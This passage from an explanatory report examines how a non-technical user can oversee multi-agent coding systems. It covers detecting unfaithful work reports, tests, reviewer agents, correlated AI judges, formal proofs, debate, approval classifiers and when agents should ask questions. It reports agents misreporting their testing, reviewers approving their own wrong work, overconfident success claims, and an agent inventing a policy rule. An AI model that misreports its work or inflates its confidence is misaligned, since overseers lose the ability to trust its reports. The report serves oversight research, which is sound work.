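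All the reports came from developers' sessions in public projects, so these results may not carry over fully to other settings. The researchers who designed the detector also decided which claims were unfaithful, and the detector may share some of their mistakes. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the four categories rather than the rest of the procedure.

The detector's main advantage for the clinic owner is that it works even if she suspects nothing. Yang and colleagues withheld all later messages from the detector, including users' complaints, so the same kind of check could run before a report reaches her. She couldn't judge the technical evidence behind an alarm, but the orchestrator could use it to correct the claim or list what remains untested.

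If the invoice worker falsely reported that it had tested refunds, a detector limited to the orchestrator's conversation could confirm only that the orchestrator had repeated the claim correctly. The detector would need the invoice worker's trajectory to find the error.

The detector would also need the owner's original message. The ten-session packages were built on a misreading, but they matched the brief and passed their tests, so the detector could flag them only by comparing them with what she wrote.

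## Whether tests and reviewing agents can replace the user's own check

A detector that compares a work report with the agents' records can show the clinic owner whether the agents did what they reported. Finding out whether the software is any good requires checking the software itself, and she can't read the code. The possible substitutes for her own check are automated tests, agents that review code, mathematical proofs, and methods that help a weak judge assess the work of a stronger system. All of them compare the software with some statement of what it should do, so their usefulness depends heavily on where that statement came from.

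### What a passing test establishes

An automated test for the clinic might mark a €60 visit as complete and check that the software creates an invoice for €60. If the test passes, the current version creates that invoice, but other cases may still fail, and €60 may be the wrong amount to bill. Several hundred tests can run after every change, though, so they are good at catching an old rule that disappears when an agent adds a new feature. Without them, the owner would have to check for missing rules by hand.

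Tests of separate parts can all pass even when the whole doesn't work. SAM, an open-source platform for running coding agents, had 828 passing tests and an automated reviewer on each of eight sets of changes. But its main feature, submitting a task for an agent to work on, did not work at all, according to SAM's *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*.

A misread requirement can get past even a complete set of tests. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, an article for the business software company Salesforce, Pandey imagines an agent that misinterprets an ambiguous requirement near the start of its work. The software builds without errors, every test passes, and the code review finds no major issues, so the team accepts the change and discovers the misreading later. Pandey writes that Salesforce faced the underlying problem when it used agents to develop a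 mobile app designer. The imagined code passed every check because the checks compared it with the agent's own interpretation of the requirement. The clinic's ten-session packages passed their tests for the same reason.

Salesforce responded by having its agents write a specification of measures of success, assumptions and open questions before writing any code. The agents then turned each measure into a test, confirmed that the test failed before the feature existed, and wrote the code to make it pass. A table linked every requirement to the code and the test that covered it.

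The team tried this on a control that lets users remove or change the link between a property and a data field. The run ended with more than 4,500 passing tests, and only one question had reached a person. Nothing in the existing project could settle whether the software should clear the whole value or keep the fixed part of it when a user removes the link. The team chose to clear the whole value, which contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification. Without the question, the software would presumably have behaved wrongly and still passed its tests.

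This is a company's account of its own process, and it covers only two pieces of work. Salesforce's agents could also look up most answers in a large existing project, while the clinic's software is new and contains very few answers for agents to look up.

### Tests by the agent that wrote the code

The clinic's plan gives the tests to a separate worker, but a single agent often writes the code and then the tests for it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests' ability to catch faults. They had five lightweight or older models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write short programs, and kept those with faults that were fairly hard to expose. They then asked the model that had written each program for tests. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct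 one.

Tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and 25% when it wrote them in a fresh conversation with only the task description. Adding the description made little difference when the models could already see the code, so they seem to have taken their expected results largely from the code. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not eliminate the difference between the same conversation and a fresh one.

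The usual measure of thoroughness, the share of lines of code that the tests run, did not help identify the weaker tests. That share was above 90% in almost every condition, but a test can run a line that produces a wrong result and still pass if that result was written into the test as the correct one.

For the clinic, this suggests giving the test worker the owner's request and withholding the finished code. Her request may be vague, but Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from deliberately weakened descriptions still caught more faults than tests written with the code in view. The test worker would need the request in the owner's own words, because a brief from the orchestrator could contain the same misreading as the code.

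Two other studies show why a count of passing tests is hard to interpret. *TDD-Agent* (2026) examined an agent that improves its tests and its code together. In most of its failures, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's hidden ones. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) found that 46% of the successful checks agents ran while repairing bugs carried no information about the bug in question. A check that would also have passed before the repair is not evidence that the repair worked. About 73% of the runs included at least one informative check, but the output did not show which checks were informative.

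Undetected mistakes also affect later work. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 real Python projects. Agents started each request from the code they had left after the previous one. Hidden tests from the original developers checked each request, and the agents never saw the results. They submitted their work when they believed it was finished, usually after their own tests had passed, but these barely lowered the chance of a mistake. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. A request that started from broken code failed about twice as often as one that started from clean code.

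Tests written from the specification alone can be wrong. When Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests this way, the developers' correct code passed only 30% to 56% of the resulting sets of tests. An agent that trusts a wrong test may change code that was already correct.

Agents' tests find real bugs. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) reports that 154 of 167 tests that seemed to reveal a fault exposed a real bug. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which compared tests by agents and humans across more than 200,000 files, found that agents covered boundary cases such as zero or missing values much more often, but the agents' tests were also more likely to give different results from one run to the next. An Anthropic agent that works out general rules a function should obey, and then tests them, found a real bug in NumPy, a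 widely used mathematics library, but proposed the wrong repair.

### How well agents review code

A reviewing agent reads a code change and returns comments or a verdict. It usually also has a description of the change's purpose and access to the rest of the project. It can notice faults that no test covers, such as a missing permission check on the clinic's invoices.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested how many bugs reviewing agents catch, using 174 changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a bug that was later reported and fixed. Nine systems reviewed the changes, and three AI judges decided whether any comment had identified the known bug. The best systems, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about 33% of all the bugs, and 46% and 49% of the most serious ones.

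Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A review can therefore contain many useful comments and still miss an important bug. All four models found more bugs when they criticised and revised their first review. Pereira and colleagues conclude that review agents should assist human reviewers and should not decide alone which changes to accept, but the clinic owner has no human reviewer for them to assist.

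Newer models don't necessarily review code better. Cuadron and Gupta had each of ten models review 2,180 finished pieces of work from the benchmark, half of them correct and half wrong. The models did not know who had written the code, and they nearly always wrote and ran their own tests. On average, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Verdicts that were right |
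|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 3% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 42% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 51% |

The Claude models and Kimi K3 approved nearly everything, while the GPT models rejected about half of the correct work. If 20% of the clinic's features were faulty and Opus 5.5 reviewed them all, about 17% of the features it approved would still be faulty, so the owner would learn very little from its approval.

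The test was hard. An agent had already submitted each wrong version as finished, so the obvious mistakes were probably gone. Reviewers may do better on careless errors in hurried work.

Several models accepted their own mistakes more often than those of other models. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong versions, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 91% and 75%. Since the reviewers weren't told which work was theirs, they may have interpreted the request the same way when reviewing as when writing. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

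So it makes sense to use a different model as the reviewer, but a fresh review by another model was still only slightly better than guessing. Separate evidence seems to help more. The detector that found 87% of unfaithful claims in work reports could compare each claim with a record of what had happened. A code reviewer with only the request and the finished code has to work out the right behaviour for itself, much as the agent that wrote the code did.

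### Why three reviewers may count as little more than one

Several reviewers can catch more errors than one if they miss different errors. If three reviewers each miss half of the errors, and their misses are independent, 0.5³ = 12.5% of the errors get past all three. If they all miss the same errors, 50% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

AI models from different companies share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt and compared the choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

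A standard formula converts this correlation into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 are therefore equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. This number measures how much statistical evidence the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

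If code reviewers who each missed half of the errors were as strongly correlated as these judges, about a third of the errors would get past all three:

| How the reviewers' misses are related | Errors past one reviewer | Past two | Past three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 50% | 39% | 34% |
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 34% figure also assumes that all three reviewers are as likely to catch an error together as to miss it together. The figure is only an illustration, because the correlation behind it comes from judging written answers, and reviewers' mistakes on code could overlap more or less.

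Earlier work found the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. This makes weaker models look more accurate than they are. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

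Using a second reviewing agent from another company may not help much. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models (0.42 and 0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of AI judge.

Mixing strong and weak models may help a little. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A group of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was more accurate, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed group had the most accurate majority of any group compared, at 71.3%.

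Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If any one of three reviewers can send work back, and each independently rejects 5% of correct code, together they send back about 14% of it. The clinic owner can't tell a false alarm from a real one, so each false alarm leads to another round of changes to software that already worked.

### What a formal proof guarantees

A test covers one case at a time, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible input. The proof starts with a specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do, and shows through a chain of logical steps that the code always meets it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step.

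Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI is well suited to writing proofs that a checker verifies. A model may produce nonsense, but the checker will reject any invalid proof and make the model try again, so nobody needs to trust the model or even read the proof.

Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had escaped detection for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

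The guarantees are strong but narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to 239 specified ways of running the libraries, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A booking system could meet that standard and still bill every patient twice, because the standard doesn't cover whether a program does what its user intended.

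The clinic would need a specification for its own work, such as "no patient can open another patient's invoice". To state this formally, someone has to decide whether a parent may open a child's invoice, and whether a therapist who is also a patient may see everyone's. The owner knows the answers, but she can't read the formal specification to check that it contains them. If it wrongly said that package patients pay a reduced price after every visit, Claude could prove that the software always follows this rule, and patients who had already paid would still be billed.

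Even people who sell formal verification acknowledge its limits. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case in which the head of Claude Code had Opus 5.5 express part of Anthropic's own software in mathematical form. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of repairs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such a run doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they write, the difficulty moves to deciding what to prove. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the method, but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

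Proofs can still catch bugs that reviewers miss. For example, category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. Proofs could also expose the bug behind the clinic's double bookings, which depend on timing that tests seldom reproduce.

### Helping a weaker judge

AI safety researchers have studied a general form of the clinic owner's problem, which is how a person can supervise a system that knows more than they do. Their methods leave the final judgment to a person and try to make that judgment easier.

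One option is to have a second model critique the code. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to do this. The critics caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but they also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports than the critic did. Those reviewers could discard a bad critique because they could read code, but the clinic owner would have to take any critique on trust.

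In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. This is the most encouraging result for non-experts, but the judges could rely on quotations that the system had checked against the story. The clinic owner would not understand a quoted line of code. A debate might help her more if it ended in something she could recognise, such as a trial invoice for a prepaid patient.

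Debate's advantage was less consistent on other kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which used weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat direct answers when the judge lacked a text that the debaters had, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information but less ability. The clinic owner cannot read the code, so giving her access to it would not put her in the position of Khan's judges.

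A model can also learn to produce work that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model could verify. People with limited time judged these solutions more accurately. Training for correct answers alone had made the solutions harder to follow. However, the clinic's owner does not know its database code the way most adults know school mathematics.

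All four studies used models that are now old. Salesforce's current process uses some of the same ideas but replaces the human judge with an agent. In Pandey's account, several agents first review the code separately, each for a different concern, such as security or accessibility. Another agent presents the best evidence in favour of the code, the reviewers challenge one another's findings, and the judge agent rules on what remains. The judge may change a pass to a failure but not the reverse, so a persuasive argument can't win approval for work that failed an earlier check. Pandey gives no figures for how many errors this process catches.

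### The case for relying on AI checks, and the reply

The argument for AI checking is that the clinic owner can check very little herself. She has almost no chance of noticing that a login page reveals which usernames exist. A reviewer that catches a third of the bugs would be a clear improvement, and tests can run hundreds of trials that she would never get round to. AI checks are very probably already better than she is at finding security flaws and hidden technical faults, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

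*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace code review by human programmers too. Part of its evidence is SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source software. An early system solved about 1.7% of them, and by late 2025 the best agents solved more than 70%. But those agents were given a description of each problem. Pereira and colleagues built their test from the same collection without giving reviewers these descriptions, and the best systems noticed only a third of the bugs. An agent that can fix a bug someone has described may still miss it in a review.

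That leaves an important role for whoever can point out the fault. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair attempt after each failed request, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Starting again without the message did not help. Telling the agents once which tests had failed worked about as well as three rounds of telling them only that verification had failed. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which something that had worked later broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

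The owner can send such a message whenever she sees a fault, and a mistaken one is unlikely to do much harm. In a trial with two of the models, about 98% of unnecessary repair rounds left correct work intact. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points. In these experiments, however, hidden tests caught every failure they covered. The owner would catch the wrong invoices but miss the insecure login page, so her messages would probably help less overall.

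The owner's check may be the only reliable one for the prepaid patients. Tests, reviewers and proofs can compare the software with her request, the brief or the specification, but if none of these includes the rule that prepaid patients should get no further bills, even a more capable checker has to guess. It might guess well, since a reviewer that saw the "sessions left" column in the patient list could suspect a mistake, but only the owner could confirm what she meant.

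Cuadron and Gupta advise users to try each feature before requesting one that builds on it, because mistakes did no further harm to later requests once they were repaired. They also recommend that multi-agent systems send the user's verdict directly to the agents that did the work, not only to the one that delegated it. If the owner reports that a prepaid patient should not have received a bill, both the invoice agent and the database agent that saved the remaining sessions as notes need to see that report.

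## When the orchestrator should stop and ask the user

Only the clinic owner knows what she meant by "ten sessions up front", so the orchestrator has to ask her, ideally before any worker builds on a guess. But every interruption takes her time, and there are many questions she can't answer, so the orchestrator has to choose what to ask and when.

### What triggers a stop

To the user, most stops look alike: a message appears, and work waits for a reply. They differ in what triggers them.

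| Kind of stop | What triggers it | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent is about to do something its settings don't let it do without permission | "Allow this command to change the database?" |
| Checkpoint | The work reaches a point that someone fixed in advance | The plan is ready, and no worker starts until the owner accepts it |
| Escalation | The agent judges that it is unsure, blocked or outside its permissions | The payment service keeps rejecting the clinic's password |
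| Clarifying question | The agent notices that the request leaves something open | "Do children pay less?" |

Clarifying questions, checkpoints and escalations can overlap, since an agent may save its questions for a checkpoint or escalate to ask a question. Usage of these terms also varies. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses "checkpoint" for any point where a system pauses for permission, clarification or other input.

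The difference between checkpoints and escalations matters most for the clinic owner. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a checkpoint stops the work however confident the agent is, which suits steps where people know beforehand that they will want a say. Escalation suits work where nobody can predict which cases will need a person, but it depends on the agent recognising when it has reached its limits.

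### Why frequent approval prompts fail

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. A project like the clinic's could easily produce hundreds of these prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

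Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, shows how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

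Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check actions beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The clinic owner can turn on automatic approval with one setting, but she would often not notice when she needed to step in. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which she could rarely do.

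Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This suggests that people think harder about plans, which come up less often and describe what the software will do. However, users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so 39% is not the share of plans in which they caught a mistake.

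Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness either. To test attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

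Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk. But the testers were professionals, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The clinic owner would probably do worse, since she might not recognise a dangerous command even if she read every prompt carefully.

Vendors have therefore begun to let software decide on most individual actions. New Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans use the classifier by default, and the tool returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Cursor reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that only about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted. A classifier like this could stop a command that deletes the patient list, but it would probably allow an invoice rule that doesn't do what the owner wanted.

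### The common rule for escalating

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule that combines the usual reasons for escalating. The agent should stop if any of these is true:

- its estimated chance of success is below a set threshold
- the action is irreversible
- the cost would exceed what it may spend without asking

Ordinary software can check the last two, given a list of irreversible actions and a spending limit. The first depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of success.

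In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show that if an escalation costs c in a person's time and a wrong action costs L, the agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. If a question takes €5 worth of the clinic owner's time and a mistake would cost €500, the threshold is 1 − 5/500, or 99%.

This works only if the agent's estimate is accurate. An agent that is right 95% of the time but estimates 99.5% would go ahead when it should ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and predicting hotel cancellations, and found that the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. The models also differed in how cautious they were. The accuracy at which a model escalated half the time ranged from about 54% to over 91%, and larger models were not consistently more or less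 cautious.

Coding agents have been similarly overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models estimate the chance that finished code changes were correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Across all the ways of asking that were tested, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. A rule to ask the user whenever the estimate was below 70% would therefore have missed most of the failures. Estimates made partway through the work were no more useful, because confidence usually fell by about the same amount in successful and failed runs. Telling the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

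Newer models may judge their own work better, but they would still get little feedback on some kinds of mistake. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), an agent working in business management software got an error message when it used a wrong field name, but usually no warning when it broke a company policy. It almost always reported success. In one case, it made up a rule that LED boards should be kept in the fridge if they were damaged. The clinic's billing mistake would not lower an agent's confidence either.

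Some triggers for stopping don't depend on confidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, lists missing evidence, failed checks, repeated contradictory observations and an exhausted budget. At the clinic, the "sessions left" column contradicts the idea of a discount, so a rule of this kind could make the database worker stop and report the column.

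### A rule for users who cannot answer technical questions

The threshold of 1 − c/L also assumes that the person gives the right answer. That assumption was reasonable in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, where the right answer was whatever people had chosen. It is also reasonable when the orchestrator asks the clinic owner about her prices, but not when it asks her how to store passwords.

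The rule below allows for wrong answers. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and no study has tested it. Suppose the agent has a default, meaning the choice it would make without asking, and let:

- p be the chance that the default is wrong
- d be the chance that the user corrects a wrong default
- e be the chance that the user overturns a right default
- L be the loss from going ahead with a wrong choice
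- c be the cost of interrupting the user

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, the user leaves a wrong default in place with probability p(1 − d) and replaces a right one with probability (1 − p)e. The expected cost of asking is therefore p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)eL + c. Subtracting this from pL gives the gain from asking:

gain = p·d·L − (1 − p)·e·L − c

Here is the result for two questions with p = 0.1, L = €500 and c = €5:

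| | How should the software protect stored passwords? | Do prepaid patients get a bill after each visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the owner corrects a wrong default (d) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Chance she overturns a right default (e) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Benefit from corrected mistakes | €2.50 | €45.00 |
| Loss from new mistakes | €22.50 | €4.50 |
| Cost of the interruption | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| **Gain from asking** | **−€25.00** | **€35.50** |

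Asking about passwords does harm because the default is usually right and the owner's answer is close to a guess. A value of 0.05 for d is consistent with Anthropic's professional testers refusing only about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 prompts. Their results also suggest that d falls as users are asked more questions, so an unnecessary question makes later ones less useful.

Setting the gain to zero shows how doubtful the default must be before asking is worthwhile. The agent should ask if p is greater than (e + c/L)/(d + e), which is 60% for the password question and about 2% for the billing question. If the user always answers correctly, so that d = 1 and e = 0, this threshold reduces to c/L, which is DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's rule.

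Higher stakes don't make it more worthwhile to ask the user a technical question. If the loss were €5,000, asking about passwords would cost the owner €205 on average. The common rule is to stop and ask the user before any irreversible action, and its weakness is that it applies even when she has no basis for an answer. The owner can decide whether to delete last year's diary. She can't confirm that the backup works, so the orchestrator should leave that to a separate check or a programmer, or choose an option that it can reverse later.

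The illustrated rule still depends on the agent's estimate of p. If the real chance of a mistake in the billing rule is 10% but the agent puts it at 1%, it will calculate a loss of about €5 from asking and won't ask. For the clinic's own rules on things like money and patient records, asking at a fixed checkpoint is safer, however confident the agent is.

### Whether coding agents notice what is missing

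An agent can ask a useful question only if it notices that something is missing. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), an early test with vague versions of real programming problems, models had difficulty telling vague instructions from complete ones. When they asked about vague instructions, their performance improved by up to 74% over working without interaction.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used a separate agent to spot missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of the vague tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. An orchestrator could similarly have one agent that only looks for gaps in the briefs.

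Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, set a harder test. They took tasks that models could usually solve and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential details in each. The agents could ask a simulated person, who supplied a detail only if the question was about it. These are the results for the software tasks, where a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

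| Model | Solved with all the details | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

All four models left most of the gaps unresolved, and in most cases roughly half or more of their questions were irrelevant. The drop in solved tasks is larger than it would be in ordinary use, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve by guessing. When they trained a fairly small model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions, it solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task.

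In normal use, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's autonomy study. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. For the clinic owner, many of these choices would resemble the password question.

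Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer because she doesn't know the problem exists. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a feature that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying them would charge customers twice. Asking this user what to do about duplicate charges might not help much, but an agent that read the records could work out what to do.

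Liu and colleagues studied 100 real conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. Users added useful requirements later, and the agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project. The agent should therefore check the project before it asks the user.

Current models are not very good at working out requirements the user hasn't stated. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the user knew at most two of five requirements, and the agent could discover the others from the project's files and behaviour. The success rates of eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with complete instructions. Neither a planning mode nor feedback from a simulated user over four submissions made up the difference. Telling the models to treat the instruction as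 evidence about what the user needed raised the share of requirements they met by 16 to 34 points compared with following it literally.

Most of this research involves changes to existing software or other fairly small tasks. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that missing information in a small fix usually affects only part of the code, whereas in a new project it can affect the whole design. The clinic's system is a new project, so a missed question could do more harm than these results suggest, and the orchestrator has fewer existing files to search for an answer.

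### When to ask

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer is worth at different times. They removed a piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that an agent with complete instructions normally took. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

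| Task and missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using online tools: the goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Coding: the goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Coding: a rule or limit | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Coding: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the tool-use tasks, information about the goal lost nearly all its value by the halfway point. In the coding tasks, an answer still raised success by 12 to 25 points when it came 90% of the way through a task. This contradicts the paper's summary, which states that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. However, the coding samples were small, and some tasks were so short that all five answers arrived at the first step, which makes late answers look better than they are. The average number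 of wasted coding steps also rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as answers came later.

Models that decided for themselves when to ask the user a question asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions each on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming 50% of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The system around the agents should therefore set some of the stops in advance. For the clinic, five stops would cover the main decisions.

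One stop belongs after the orchestrator has drafted the briefs and before any worker starts. The owner can easily correct the goal then, as she could have done with the ten-session packages. The orchestrator should look through the patient list and price list before it writes its questions, because many gaps become visible only during the work. On database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had just the task description.

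The orchestrator should also stop before it does anything irreversible or public, such as emailing every patient or taking a payment. These stops need not be frequent, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps a stop of this kind even though he uses automatic approval for all his own coding. He personally checks the reviews that Claude writes of other people's work.

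Disagreement between workers is another reason to stop. If the database worker finds a count of remaining sessions while the invoice worker is building a discount, at least one has misunderstood the clinic's rules. The orchestrator should first check whether the owner's messages settle the matter, and it has no reason to ask her about a purely technical disagreement. Agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted whether tasks would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct.

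The owner should decide on any change in scope or cost because it is her money and her clinic. Suppose the agents find that refunds require a payment service with a monthly fee. The orchestrator might treat the fee as a minor detail, but the owner may prefer to handle her few refunds by hand. A spending limit would catch the fee only if it covered the clinic's future bills as well as the cost of running the agents.

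The last stop comes before release, when she can still try the software without affecting any patients. This is late to discover that the agents misunderstood the goal, but the coding results suggest that a late correction is usually much better than none.

### Passing on a worker's question

A worker that notices a gap often has no way to ask the user, so the orchestrator has to pass the question on. The orchestrator could add wrong details when it does this, as orchestrators did in Stojanovska and colleagues' study when they wrote requests for workers.

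If the database worker sees the "sessions left" column, it should send the orchestrator its question, the evidence that prompted it, and what it would do by default. If the orchestrator is already treating packages as discounts, it might ask the owner, "Should the discount apply to patients with sessions left?" This question assumes the mistaken view, and she could easily say yes. The orchestrator should include the worker's question and evidence with any simpler version it writes: "The patient list counts the sessions each patient has left. Have these patients already paid for them?"

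The orchestrator should then pass the user's exact answer to every worker the answer affects, and correct the plan and the briefs so that workers that start later don't repeat the mistake.

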